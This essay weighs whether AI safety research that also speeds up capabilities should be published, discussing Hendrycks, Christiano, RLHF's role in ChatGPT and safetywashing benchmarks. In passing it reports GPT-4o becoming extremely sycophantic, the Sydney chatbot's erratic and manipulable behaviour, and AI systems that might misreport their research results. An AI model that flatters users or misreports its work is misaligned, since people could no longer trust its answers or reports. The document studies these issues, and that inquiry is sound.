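The philosopher Charlotte Unruh offers a reply that suits dual-use research particularly well. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) suggests that doing harm is worse than allowing it only when an action increases somebody's *ex ante* risk, the risk as judged before the outcome is known. The remote effects of driving to the shop are as likely to help any given person as to hurt them, so they give you no special reason to stay at home, but the danger to a pedestrian in front of the car still counts.

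Research papers can be divided in the same way. A paper that explains how to get a model to help with a cyberattack puts the likely victims at greater risk from the day it comes out. A paper that might affect AI development in ways nobody can describe doesn't raise anyone's risk in this sense. The hard cases lie in between. For example, a researcher who finds a design that needs a fifth less computation can see that companies would probably use it to train stronger models, even if she can't say who would be harmed.

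MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a similar defence. They describe an ambulance with an automatic system that prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more deaths among the patients on board. Everyone in the town might be safer with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think the town still shouldn't use it. If risk means a person's overall chance of coming to harm, Unruh's view seems to allow the ambulance. One could object that the ambulance creates a new and specific danger to pedestrians, which should count separately even if the ambulance makes the town safer overall. Someone who judged research that way would consider each identifiable danger a paper creates, as well as its net effect.

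Richard Chappell's *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses a different reply, which he credits to David O'Brien. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to intend harm, or to use it as a means, than to cause it as a side effect. If the special constraint applies only to intended harm, it doesn't forbid everyday activities like shopping, because shoppers don't intend to hurt anyone in the far future. Chappell adds that side effects can still make an action wrong if they outweigh its benefits. He also doubts that this reply would satisfy most non-consequentialists, who would want to condemn a driver who runs over one person on the way to saving five, even though that death is only a side effect.

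Applied to safety research, this reply leads to the weighing norm. A capabilities externality is unintended by definition, so the doctrine of double effect never forbids one outright and requires only that the benefit be large enough. That may be too lenient towards a researcher who can see exactly how others will misuse her work and publishes it anyway.

A commenter on Chappell's post proposed reducing a person's responsibility according to how many other decisions lie between the action and the harm. Chappell replied that this would excuse too much in the case of the magician's box, where the chain can be any length but the death happens in front of you. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* suggests counting an action as a cause only if it makes the outcome more likely than the alternatives would. By this test, the marriage of the author's parents caused the author's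 birth, but the mother's schoolteacher didn't, even though the teacher may have been one of the conditions for it. This is close to Unruh's idea, and it separates cases better than counting decisions does, because a paper can be several decisions away from an accident and still make it much more likely.

The argument depends on an action's foreseeable benefits being small compared with its unpredictable effects. MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred response is that this may not be true of actions meant to improve the whole long-term future, such as work to prevent an engineered pandemic. On this view, trying to reduce the risk of extinction is one of the few things that people may do. The argument that seemed to support the strict norm would therefore permit much safety research while forbidding most other activities. The permission applies only if the research can be expected to do far more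 good than harm, so the researcher still has to weigh the two.

### What biologists owe

Biologists have had to deal with the same question in practice. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, describes a basic conflict between the freedom of science and the duty to avoid causing harm, and asks how far scientists are responsible when others misuse their results. In the same year, Frida Kuhlau and her co-authors tried to say which duties are reasonable. Their paper, *Taking due care* (2008), responded to growing concern about bioterrorism, which had led people to propose a range of new obligations for life scientists. It set out five criteria for the harms that scientists have a duty to prevent:

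- Preventing the harm falls within their professional responsibility.
- They have the professional capacity and ability to prevent it.
- They can reasonably foresee it.
- It is greater than the benefits of the work.
- Nobody can prevent it more easily by other means.

By these criteria, nobody can ask life scientists to prevent bioterrorism in general, because that is mainly a job for governments and beyond scientists' abilities. But it is reasonable to expect scientists to consider how their own research might do harm. According to CRB, the research ethics centre at Uppsala University, Kuhlau's later doctoral thesis on the subject argues that researchers should always consider possible negative implications, report activities that concern them, and be prepared to sometimes limit the spread of their results.

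These criteria require researchers to foresee only what a competent person could reasonably expect, which answers the complaint about foresight. They also limit what researchers have to give up, because a possible harm matters only when it is larger than the benefit. The last criterion adds a division of labour, which the strict norm lacks. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) reports scholarly agreement that everyone involved in such research has ethical responsibilities, not just the researchers. If a company can prevent a harm by delaying a product, a researcher may not need to prevent it by leaving a problem unsolved.

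The criteria work best when the danger is specific. A biologist who makes a virus more contagious can describe how it might hurt people, but someone who makes a language model slightly more efficient has to predict a chain of commercial decisions. The criterion of proportion also depends on the judgment of the person applying it, and a researcher who wants to publish will find it easy to believe that the benefits are larger than the harms.

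### The case for a rule anyway

That difficulty underlies the best defence of a strict rule, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has given in several places. A person can accept that the right decision has the best balance of good and harm, and still do better by following a simple rule than by trying to work out the balance each time. For example, a bank may forbid its staff to approve their own loans, although some of those loans would be sound, because it doesn't trust anyone to judge their own application fairly.

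In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask safety researchers to show that they have improved the balance between safety and general capabilities, and say that those who want to be more cautious should avoid increasing general capabilities at all. In a later forum discussion, Hendrycks still thought the balance was the correct standard for judging research, but he recommended the cautious option to everyone in practice. He argued that researchers face uncertainty, competition, strong incentives to build more capable models, and a tendency to believe what suits them, so they should aim for minimal externalities when choosing what to work on. He thought this was especially important if many more people were going to join the field.

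The rule is more practical than the strict norm because researchers can test whether they are following it. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, or noticing when a model receives something unlike what it saw in training. Image classifiers that do well on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could raise a safety score by building a better classifier. They wouldn't count that as a clear gain for safety, since the field is improving classifiers anyway, but they would count a method that detects more anomalies without making the classifier more accurate. Hendrycks and a colleague have estimated elsewhere that if this trend continued, even a classifier with perfect accuracy would score only about 88% on anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50%, so better classifiers alone wouldn't solve the problem.

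The same approach can help a researcher choose between versions of a project. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide a model's truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence) and honesty (reporting what it believes). Making a model more accurate also makes it more capable, so they suggest working on calibration and honesty instead. They are similarly wary of RLHF, because people prefer answers from smarter models.

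They also respond to researchers who say they need to advance capabilities to study future dangers. They argue that many important safety problems don't require this, and that many other people are already working on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and study the systems those people build. They are equally doubtful of organisations that want to race ahead because they believe their own motives are purer. Even if such an organisation could keep its lead, the money might do more good spent on safety research.

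Hendrycks's view does not support a strict norm of avoiding every possible harm. He acknowledges that safer systems are easier to deploy, which could bring dangerous AI closer, but he thinks this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also says that worrying about every such effect proves too much. Even talking about the risk of extinction might attract attention and investment to AI, but he considers that a poor reason to give up safety research or keep it secret.

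### Ten units of safety for one of capabilities

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, disagreed in that discussion. He thought avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He said he was not much inclined to think that ends justify means, but he thought most of the good arguments for strict moral rules didn't apply here.

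His alternative was to judge a project by its safety progress minus *X* times the amount by which it speeds up AI development. *X* is the exchange rate, or the number of units of safety needed to make up for one unit of capabilities. He measured a unit by the labour needed to make the advance. For example, he thought a project that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities was better than one that produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities.

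Under his formula, the pure project is worth 1 and the mixed project is worth 10 − *X*, so the mixed project is better whenever *X* is below 9.

| Value of *X* | Value of the mixed project | Compared with the pure project, worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Much better |
| 5 | 5 | Better |
| 9 | 1 | Equally good |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | Worse, but better than nothing |
| 20 | −10 | Worse, and harmful overall |

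The example also shows a problem with Hendrycks's suggestion to judge research by its ratio of safety to capabilities. A project that adds nothing to capabilities has an infinite ratio, so it would always rank highest, even if it did almost nothing for safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word "ratio" loosely, alongside "balance", so they may not intend this. But any standard that compares projects of different sizes needs something like *X*.

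Nobody in the discussion offered a measured value for *X*. People who, like Leake, think alignment mostly needs more time will set it high. It is probably lower if one unit of work makes little difference to the much larger field of capabilities research. Christiano thought safety research sped up progress very little, and complained that he hadn't seen reasonable-looking estimates that justified so much concern about externalities.

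Uncertainty about *X* doesn't by itself favour the minimal-externalities rule. Suppose *X* is equally likely to be 1 or 13. The mixed project is then worth either 9 or −3, which averages 3, still better than the pure project's 1. A researcher who wants the best average result only needs to know the average value of *X*. She might reasonably be more cautious if the bad outcome were irreversible, but she could allow for that by counting that outcome as more harmful when she estimates *X*.

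Bias is a more serious problem. She might sincerely report 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, having overestimated the first and underestimated the second, each by a factor of two. The real figures are then 5 and 2, so the project is worth 5 − 2*X* and beats the pure project only if *X* is below 2. If *X* is 0.5, she has still made the right choice. If *X* is 5, she thinks the project is worth 5 when it is really worth −5. Hendrycks's rule would have prevented that mistake, but it would also have stopped her from doing the better project when *X* was low. His argument therefore works only if researchers are biased and *X* is fairly large.

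The rule doesn't remove the need for judgement, either, because someone has to decide what counts as a capability. Hendrycks considered robustness and honesty to be mostly free of externalities. Christiano disagreed. He argued that companies hold back many products because their models are unreliable or confidently say false things, so fixing these faults would make the products more valuable. Hendrycks replied that he meant general abilities such as reasoning, planning and efficiency, not commercial value. He thought these abilities were measurable and mattered most for AI development. This definition makes his rule easier to apply, but only by leaving out the harm that comes from making products easier to sell.

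Hendrycks was prepared to change the list of safe topics as the evidence changed. At the time, he said, making image classifiers harder to fool reduced their accuracy on ordinary images. If this work ever became the best way to increase accuracy, he thought capabilities researchers would rush to do it and safety researchers should move to something else. Moving makes sense if others will then do the work just as well, but less sense if they take only the parts that improve accuracy.

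Christiano had more sympathy for a narrower rule against building larger models sooner in order to study their dangers. Building them sooner has a greater effect on capabilities because the researchers are increasing capabilities on purpose. They also lose less by waiting, since most of the research will be just as easy once such models exist. By contrast, a researcher who avoids every project with an externality may never do the most useful work in some areas. Christiano also thought critics should object when a company deliberately creates excitement about a product, not when safety research makes the product workable. Kuhlau's last criterion supports this view, because a company can choose how to release a model much more easily than a researcher can control what her findings lead to.

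Christiano better explains which research is worth doing, since a large gain in safety can justify a small gain in capabilities. But his formula is only useful if the numbers people put into it are roughly right. The tests that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would help people estimate those numbers, even if they reject the minimal-externalities rule. A researcher who has measured how much her method improves general performance will find it harder to persuade herself that the effect is negligible.

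### A duty that researchers could meet

A reasonable duty would cover harms that a researcher can foresee with proper effort. She should ask who might use the result and for what, because otherwise people could avoid responsibility by not thinking about it. She doesn't need to predict every use, but if she has good reason to expect that someone will use her work to cause harm, she can't ignore that danger merely because it depends on someone else's actions.

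The effort a researcher puts into avoiding harm should be in proportion to what could go wrong. Someone who studies how to make a model give advice on biological weapons should check her plans much more carefully than someone who studies why chatbots flatter their users. A researcher is obliged to abandon her work only if the harm would outweigh the benefit. If the benefit is greater, she should still look for a safer way to get it, perhaps by sharing the conclusions of a dangerous test without the method.

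A researcher should answer for what she is competent to judge and able to control. An interpretability researcher can test whether a new design costs less to train, but she can predict how investors will react to it no better than anyone else. The company is responsible for deciding when to release a product, and if it already has a dangerous model in use, it has a duty to keep looking for the model's faults.

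Under this duty, the researcher who finds a design that needs a fifth less computation has to consider the saving, since she knows about it and can measure it. She might publish the mechanism and leave out the design. The researchers who described induction heads would have had to consider whether their finding suggested a better kind of model, but they wouldn't have failed in their duty just because another team later found one.

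## How much safety research speeds up AI development

Christiano's formula needs an estimate of how much safety research speeds up capabilities. He gave one in 2023, in a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post in which researchers at the AI company Conjecture criticised people who advance capabilities in the hope of helping alignment. The estimate has three factors:

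- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research.
- *B* is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore side effects, as a share of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- *C* is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

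Suppose *A* is 10%. While safety researchers advance their own field by a month, they advance capabilities by *A* × *B* = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months, or about seven hours. Since *C* is 10, the harm from those seven hours equals the benefit of three days of safety progress. The harm is therefore *A* × *B* × *C* = 10% of the benefit. If *A* is 1%, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

*C* is the hardest factor to interpret. If dangerous AI arrives a month sooner, the world loses a month of preparation, which might include new laws and better security as well as safety research. In Christiano's figure, safety research is about a tenth of this preparation, so losing a month of all of it is ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research alone. He thought *C* had been much lower in the past, when there was little preparation to lose, and that it would rise as more people responded to AI.

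He thought most corrections would lower the estimate. Advanced AI also gets closer as computing power grows, companies learn from selling products, and more people acquire the necessary skills. If capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of this progress, as he believed, the harm is at most 3% of the benefit, and his best guess was about 1%. He also warned that avoiding certain topics does more harm than it seems to, because researchers crowd into the remaining ones and get in one another's way. He guessed that avoiding 30% of topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%. Four times can't be literally true, since it would mean losing 120% of the work, but some crowding is plausible.

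### When withholding would pay

In the discussion of Leake's post, a commenter made another rough calculation. The commenter thought that capabilities researchers outnumbered safety researchers by more than ten to one, so if every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was equally good at it, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster. The commenter also assumed that safety research would slow by half if safety researchers stopped publishing. On those numbers, withholding research seemed very hard to justify.

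This leaves out *C*, which is needed to compare a percentage of capabilities progress with a percentage of safety progress. Combining the two calculations fixes this. Withholding loses half of safety progress and at best prevents a capabilities gain of *A* × *B*, which is equivalent to *A* × *B* × *C* in safety progress. Withholding is therefore better if *C* is greater than 0.5 ÷ (*A* × *B*). The break-even values below come from this formula, and all the inputs are guesses.

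| *A* | *B* | Capabilities gain prevented | Withholding wins if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 50 |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 500 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10% | 5 |

Christiano had the impression that many people concerned about safety put *B* near 100%, and near 1,000% for good alignment work. He considered this the most interesting disagreement, and with *C* at 10, the value he chose, it can determine whether withholding is better. If *A* is 10%, for example, withholding is better only when *B* is above 50%. The table has no row with *A* at 10% and *B* at 1,000%, because safety researchers would then account for all progress in capabilities.

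If *B* were above 100%, safety researchers would advance capabilities more by accident than they could on purpose. That could happen if they had better ideas than everyone else. In the discussion with Hendrycks, one participant argued that some of the most valuable ideas did come from safety researchers, because they were unusually good at picturing human-level AI and looked for more interesting designs than ever-larger networks. Christiano replied that such ideas had mostly not mattered to progress. He thought the field had put too much faith in clever ideas and spent too little on making models bigger, and that safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by correcting that mistake, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they did this deliberately, so it is weak evidence about *B*, which measures side effects.

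The assumed slowdown matters as much as *B*. If researchers could share their work privately and lose only 5% of their progress, every break-even value would be a tenth as large. With *A* and *B* both at 10%, withholding would then be better whenever *C* was above 5, so it would be better on Christiano's own figures. If half of the withheld findings leaked or were soon rediscovered by capabilities researchers, the break-even values would double.

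A field-wide average is also little help in deciding whether to publish a particular paper. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* tries to adapt the three factors to a single publication, but concedes that hard numbers are essentially impossible to produce. It also redefines *A* as the number of people who would use the paper for safety, divided by the number who would use it for capabilities. A higher *A* is then better, so multiplying the factors no longer gives the ratio of harm to benefit. Comparing safety progress with capabilities progress directly is easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper saves safety researchers ten days and capabilities researchers half a day. If *C* is 10, the harm is equivalent to losing five days of safety progress, so publishing is still worthwhile, and if *C* is 20, the harm equals the benefit.

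### Whether small accelerations grow

The Conjecture researchers had argued that small accelerations are more dangerous than they look. Progress is roughly exponential for a time, so they thought a small push now could bring catastrophe much closer. They also warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, the total would quickly add up. Christiano's estimate includes that total because it covers the whole field, but it doesn't account for compounding.

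One commenter replied that under exponential growth, an early advance saves no more time than a late one of the same proportion. Suppose the level of capabilities, *L*, grows at a rate proportional to itself, so that d*L*/d*t* = *kL*. A discovery that raises *L* by a factor of 1 + *j* then brings every later level forward by ln(1 + *j*) ÷ *k*. For example, if capabilities double every year, a 1% improvement saves about five days, whenever it comes. The difference in capabilities with and without the discovery grows, but the time between the two curves stays the same. Commenters also noticed that the "small" push in Conjecture's graph was roughly a doubling of capabilities.

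Another commenter asked about faster-than-exponential growth. Compounding wouldn't matter in that case, as long as the speed of progress depended only on the level already reached. A discovery would save exactly the time the field would otherwise have taken to make the same progress.

Compounding does matter if a discovery permanently raises the rate of growth, for instance by attracting more money and people. If dangerous AI is ten years away and a discovery makes capabilities grow 1% faster from now on, it arrives about 36 days sooner. If it is two years away, the same discovery brings it forward by about a week. The Conjecture researchers were therefore right to worry about early effects on investment, even though their graph didn't show why.

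Christiano thought slower progress later would offset part of any acceleration. If researchers hold back a useful technique, they widen the gap between what existing AI systems could do and what people have got them to do, known as an overhang, and progress is faster when somebody closes it later. He considered it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because building computers and training people still take time. Safety researchers would then lose a year at today's level of AI but gain half a year close to the danger, and these would cancel out if time close to the danger is twice as useful for safety work.

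On this basis, he believed that speeding up AI had probably been beneficial until around GPT-3 and harmful since. The Conjecture researchers put the change nearer to GPT-2. If either is right, *C* may have been negative when some of the disputed research was done.

The evidence for such a reversal is weak. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts described preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies. If a large advance only brought later progress forward, smaller advances should have followed for a while. The group found no sign of this, though the commenter said the data were limited and the analysis far from rigorous.

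### RLHF and ChatGPT

RLHF is an important historical test of *B*. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted a basic way of training AI on human judgements, so that researchers could see where it failed and move on to harder methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022. Hendrycks charged that an alignment team's work had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier. He said its early arrival was making Google more competitive in AI and drawing many billions of dollars into attempts to build human-level systems.

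Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially. He said that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered to them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He added that Anthropic, which had many of the same people, was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system.

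Christiano thought the way OpenAI presented ChatGPT mattered much more. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant anybody could use, whereas OpenAI had aimed its earlier models at software developers. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and the public hadn't noticed. In his exchange with Hendrycks, he pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. This suggests ChatGPT's effect on investment depended heavily on OpenAI's decision to release it, though RLHF may still have been necessary to make it worth releasing.

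Comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gives only limited evidence of how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI trained the first model to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and used full RLHF for its successor. Christiano saw comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, but OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data. Both models also learned from human ratings, so comparing them can't show how good a chatbot would have been without any human feedback.

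The other comparison was with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot whose erratic behaviour embarrassed the company in early 2023. Habryka thought, based partly on another writer's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, he said, RLHF was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. It repeated itself in ways that better models trained without RLHF did not, and it searched the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it.

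They came closer to agreeing about the overall size of the effect. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had increased AI investment by $10 billion, compared with total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano thought an increase of 2% to 5% was reasonable. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building such systems and thought there was some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition.

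These guesses give rough values for *B*. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which comes to at least four to eight weeks. About 300 weeks passed between the beginning of 2017 and ChatGPT's release, so RLHF would account for 1.3% to 2.7% of the progress in that period. *B* was then 13% to 27% if safety researchers made up 10% of the field, or 130% to 270% if they made up 1%. Even if RLHF was responsible for all of ChatGPT's effect, Christiano's guess of one to four weeks gives a *B* of 3% to 13% if safety researchers made up 10% of the field, and ten times that if they made up 1%.

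The ratio of harm to benefit doesn't depend on *A* here, because a smaller *A* means a proportionally larger *B*. If *C* is 10, the harm from RLHF is 13% to 27% of the benefit of all safety research in the period by Habryka's figures, and 3% to 13% by Christiano's. Neither range would justify giving up half of all safety research, but Habryka's would justify giving up a tenth if that were enough to prevent the acceleration.

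RLHF looks worse if its own safety benefits have to outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. If it brought dangerous AI forward by four to eight weeks and *C* is 10, it needed to advance safety research by 40 to 80 weeks. In his lowest estimate, given in a footnote, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. That would require perhaps a month or two of safety progress.

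He argued that the benefits were substantial because RLHF let researchers study real failures instead of speculating about them, and because several more ambitious alignment methods use the same components. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well with GPT-3-era models. He had expected methods such as debate to start producing interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He thought the most compelling argument against the impact of his work was that researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

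If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work on it did less harm but also less good. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* said this would make Christiano's work neutral. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, so one still has to compare the effects of doing it early. Habryka recalled that people who worked on RLHF had defended it differently in earlier arguments with him. They had said it might well not have happened without them, and had disagreed with him mainly about whether it removed an obstacle to selling AI.

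### What interpretability has contributed

The H3 case is better documented than the RLHF case because Fu and colleagues directly credited the work on induction heads. It is also much smaller, and it shows that *B* is above zero for interpretability but not how far above.

In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan said other researchers had credited interpretability with advances, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had lasted as models grew. When asked for exceptions besides attention, a commenter named three standard parts of modern networks: connections that let information skip layers, better ways of representing word order, and a way to keep a network's internal values in a stable range. Hendrycks went further than Chan and said he couldn't name a time when interpretability had made a state-of-the-art model more accurate.

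In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts gives examples of interpretability research improving AI models. He notes that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining an image classifier's decisions to find a state-of-the-art design, and that studying vision models led to an improvement called register tokens. He also says that researchers found better ways to represent word order by examining what Transformers had learned, which helped current models read very long texts. He argues that all major innovations depend on extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave.

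Potts's examples make Hendrycks's claim hard to defend, but they don't imply a large *B*. Potts counts informal analysis and trial and error as interpretability, including work by people whose only aim was a better model, whereas *B* concerns what safety researchers contribute by accident. If a capabilities team studies attention to improve it and succeeds, we learn that understanding networks is useful, but not how often someone who studies networks for safety will improve them.

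Potts is optimistic about interpretability's long-term value for safety, but thinks it hasn't yet come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internal workings didn't help anyone foresee or fix the problem. One commenter on the H3 case complained that far more papers used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment. The commenter could name only one new alignment method, which steers a model by adding to its internal activations, though others suggested a couple more.

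Christiano's estimate assumes that safety research produces real safety progress. If the benefit is a fifth of what researchers think, a harm he would put at 10% of the benefit is 50% of it. He believed that many arguments about capabilities externalities were really about whether the safety work helps, because people who worry about externalities often think it doesn't. In that case they should say so, since work that doesn't help would be a waste even without side effects.

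### Safety scores that rise with capability

Broader evidence comes from the tests researchers use to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models score better on these tests simply because they are more capable. Hendrycks co-wrote the study, which develops his earlier argument that researchers should measure this instead of relying on intuition.

The team collected scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning from 27 base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, and 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between chat models, so the team used it as a measure of general capability. They then compared each model's rank on this measure with its rank on each safety test. A correlation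 of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means they are reversed. The team called correlations below 40% low. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%.

| Safety test | What it measures in chat models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
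| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Some of these tests can't distinguish safety progress from general progress. A company could train a larger model, report a higher score on TruthfulQA, and present this as an advance in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They found that Google DeepMind had reported a high score on part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's designers had included that part only as an ordinary question-answering comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

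These correlations still don't measure *B*, because they show how safety scores change as models become more capable, whereas *B* is the effect of safety research on capabilities. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across chat models, because it rewards correct answers as well as appropriate confidence. But Ren and colleagues say that it may work well for comparing different calibration methods on a single model. A researcher could therefore improve a model's Brier score by fixing its overconfidence, without making the model more accurate.

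A low correlation doesn't rule out side effects either. More capable models in the study were more sycophantic, so making models larger wouldn't have solved the problem. But a method that reduces sycophancy might also make a model better at reasoning or easier to sell. Ren and colleagues studied tests rather than safety methods, so they didn't measure these effects. To estimate *B* for a safety method, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it, compare general capabilities, and find out whether other developers adopted the method.

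Their results matter more for the benefit side of Christiano's estimate. Someone who spends a year raising scores on MT-Bench may be doing ordinary capabilities work and calling it safety research. For that kind of work, *B* could be close to 100% and the safety benefit close to zero. The models they studied are now old, and newer ones might give different correlations, but researchers can still mistake general progress for safety progress.

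### Rare, large effects

Most of the documented side effects are small, which seems to favour a low *B*. Chan was cautious about that inference because so few advances in capabilities last that each new case provides very little information, while a single important one could have a very large effect. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction.

A lack of observed harm is weak evidence that safety papers are harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one safety paper in 200 brings dangerous AI forward by 60 days and the rest have no effect. There is then about a 61% chance that the first 100 papers will all be harmless. Yet the average paper brings dangerous AI forward by 0.3 days, so with *C* at 10 it has to advance safety research by three days to be worth publishing. After seeing no harm from 100 papers, we could only be fairly confident that fewer than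 about 3% of such papers were dangerous.

However, the argument doesn't show that the rare harm is likely. It applies equally to benefits, since one paper in 200 might solve an important alignment problem while the other 199 achieve little. Someone who wants to withhold research on this ground needs a reason to expect a rare harm, as Chan told Leake, and a reason to think such harms outweigh the rare benefits.

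RLHF is the best candidate for such a rare event. By Habryka's estimate, it had a far larger effect than H3 probably did, so including it would make the average several times higher. Whether to include it depends on how much credit RLHF deserves for ChatGPT, which the comparisons between models didn't settle. The record therefore supports a *B* well below 100% for most safety papers, but the average is much less certain.

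### When AI systems do the research

Christiano's estimate counted human researchers. As AI systems do more of the work, headcount becomes a poorer guide to how fast each field advances. Suppose a company has 90 people working on capabilities and 10 on safety, so *A* is 10%. AI assistants then make the capabilities staff ten times as productive and the safety staff three times as productive. Such a gap is plausible because an AI system can test many ways of improving a score, while much alignment research has no clear score to improve. Measured by output, *A* falls to 30 ÷ (900 + 30), or about 3%.

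If *B* and *C* stayed the same, the harm would fall from 10% of the benefit to about 3%. But the situation would be more dangerous, because capabilities would be getting further ahead of safety. Christiano's ratio measures only whether safety research is worth its side effects, so a lower value doesn't mean safety research is keeping up with capabilities. Laboratories' figures on how much work their models do would help to estimate *A* only if the figures separated safety from capabilities. A count of code or experiments wouldn't be enough, since it wouldn't show how much faster either field was advancing.

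*B* could rise if AI systems can search thousands of safety papers for possible improvements and test them easily. Gao's objection that people rarely know which ideas are correct would then be weaker, and an untested suggestion in a paper would be more useful to a capabilities team, although limited computing power would still restrict the number of tests. Some safety research would also advance capabilities more directly. For example, a method that stops AI systems from misreporting their research results would make them safer but also better at improving the next model.

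The effect on *C* depends on how well safety researchers can use the same tools. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work in 2023 was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, because researchers would then have dangerous systems to study. If AI assistants also let them do several months' work in one, losing a month at that stage would be far worse than losing one when OpenAI was developing RLHF. A speedup too small to matter in 2018 could then be a good reason to keep a paper private.

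## Effects on people entering the field

A norm about publishing may affect how many people join the field, whether they stay and how quickly they improve, though Christiano's estimate takes the number of safety researchers as given. Researchers argued about these effects in 2023 in the comments under *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a post about work on aligning AI systems built with current methods.

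### A newcomer's case for caution

The post came from a newcomer to alignment who wanted to publish something but didn't trust their own reasons for doing so. The newcomer wrote that people tell themselves an idea could matter for alignment while they develop it, then tell themselves it probably isn't very good when they decide whether to publish. The newcomer had also used the excuse that someone so new wouldn't have any real impact.

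One author asked researchers to consider three dangers before publishing. The work might advance capabilities more than alignment, make AI easier to sell, or align a system only partly and so produce a worse outcome than failing to align it. The author adapted Christiano's estimate to help assess the first two dangers. They added that one person's analysis, however careful, isn't evidence that a paper is safe, so researchers should think hard about whom to show it to. They expected the checks to place little burden on alignment research because they would be quick.

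Nanda replied that the excuse was correct for newcomers. Beginners find it exciting to believe they are contributing to alignment, and this belief helps them get to the point of doing useful work, but at first they are probably mistaken. He thought newcomers wildly overestimate the harms of publishing, which makes them anxious and much more likely to give up, and he wished people would stop encouraging this.

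The author answered that publishing a paper because you wrongly think it is great does no harm, but publishing because you wrongly think a beginner's work must be safe is worse, since you may not be able to undo the result. They admitted that they probably did overthink the harms, but thought a simple assessment would take only a few minutes and would tell a newcomer whether to consult someone more experienced, as they were doing themselves.

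Nanda said that many newcomers become paralysed by the fear of doing accidental harm. He found the questions in the assessment ridiculously hard and said he struggled to apply similar ones to his own work. Having to ask a senior person can also discourage publication. Nanda said he would publish fewer blog posts himself if he felt he had to run each one past Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher. A large enough benefit could justify these drawbacks, but he very much doubted that people's first projects offered one. A possible exception was a newcomer whom experienced people had often praised, but that person could ask them for advice.

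The author later added a note at the top of the post agreeing with Nanda. The author had been determined never to advance capabilities, even slightly or indirectly, and now believed this had hurt their progress. They still thought that people shouldn't publish research that blatantly advances capabilities, and that the post's analysis could be useful.

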